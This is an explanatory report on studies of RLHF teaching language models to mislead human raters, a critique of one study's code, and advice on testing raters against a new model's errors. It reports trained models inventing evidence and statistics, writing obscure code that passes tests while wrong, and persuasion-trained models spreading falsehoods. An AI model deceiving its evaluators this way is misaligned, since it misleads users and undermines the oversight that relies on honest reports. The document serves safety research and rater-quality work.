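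The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their decline in accuracy. The decline was also widespread, as between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the setup.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

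None of these evaluators had supplied the judgements used to train the models. Using new raters may therefore not solve Ziegler and colleagues' problem if the new raters check answers the same way the old ones did.

### A flaw in the question-answering experiment

The question-answering results probably overstate what ordinary training would do. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious problems. The software cut off the passages so early that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer, and the reward models never saw the passages. The language model often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't tell whether it had, so training mostly rewarded arguments that sounded good.

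Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after fixing these problems. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but in the original study accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they put the missing-passage problems back and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance.

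An online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who don't have time to check a long document.

The second argument has some merit, because many raters can't check every claim. But the evaluators in the study had the passage and could look up at least part of it in three minutes. A reward model that never sees the passage represents the extreme case of a rater who can't check anything. The original paper didn't mention either limitation and presented its method as standard practice.

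The critique undermines only part of the study. Evaluators did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues didn't retest that finding or rerun the programming experiment. They found that about a third of the experiment's problem descriptions were cut short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of its effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, although its reward came from simple tests instead of people's judgements.

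Together, the original study and the failed replication suggest that the danger depends on how much the people or programs giving the reward can check. The model learned to persuade when they could check nothing, but it learned to answer correctly when the reward model had the passage.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which models played a prosecutor and were trained only to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Training made false information and misrepresentation much more common, especially when the juror was harder to persuade. The juror wasn't a human rater, and no developer would choose this goal for a chatbot. But the result suggests that training raters only to be sceptical could backfire. If they demand more evidence but don't check it, a model can satisfy them by inventing it.

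### Testing raters on the new model's mistakes

A rater who passed a test on last year's responses may do much worse on responses from a model trained on last year's judgements. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators caught 70% of the faulty programs on average before the model was trained. An evaluator who started at that rate might catch only 52% afterwards, but would still score 70% on a test that used the old programs.

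Developers therefore need new gold items after each major round of training, besides those they add to guard against leaks. They can mix old and new errors in the same test to find out why a score has changed. If raters still catch the old errors but miss the new ones, the model's mistakes have become harder to spot, and the raters need practice on the new kind. If they miss both, they have probably become less careful or have less time. To detect a fall in the score from 70% to 52%, developers would need roughly 115 independent judgements of each kind of error, and somewhat more if a few raters supply most of them.

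The developer needs to find the new errors without relying on the same raters. Mistakes that raters have already flagged in their daily work are the easiest to collect, but those are the ones they can catch, so a test built from them would miss any error that training had made more convincing. The developer can instead use questions with known answers, or pay specialists to check a random sample of responses without a time limit, including responses that raters approved. Wen and colleagues could measure the decline only because they had answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and an average of 34 tests for each programming problem, to check responses against.
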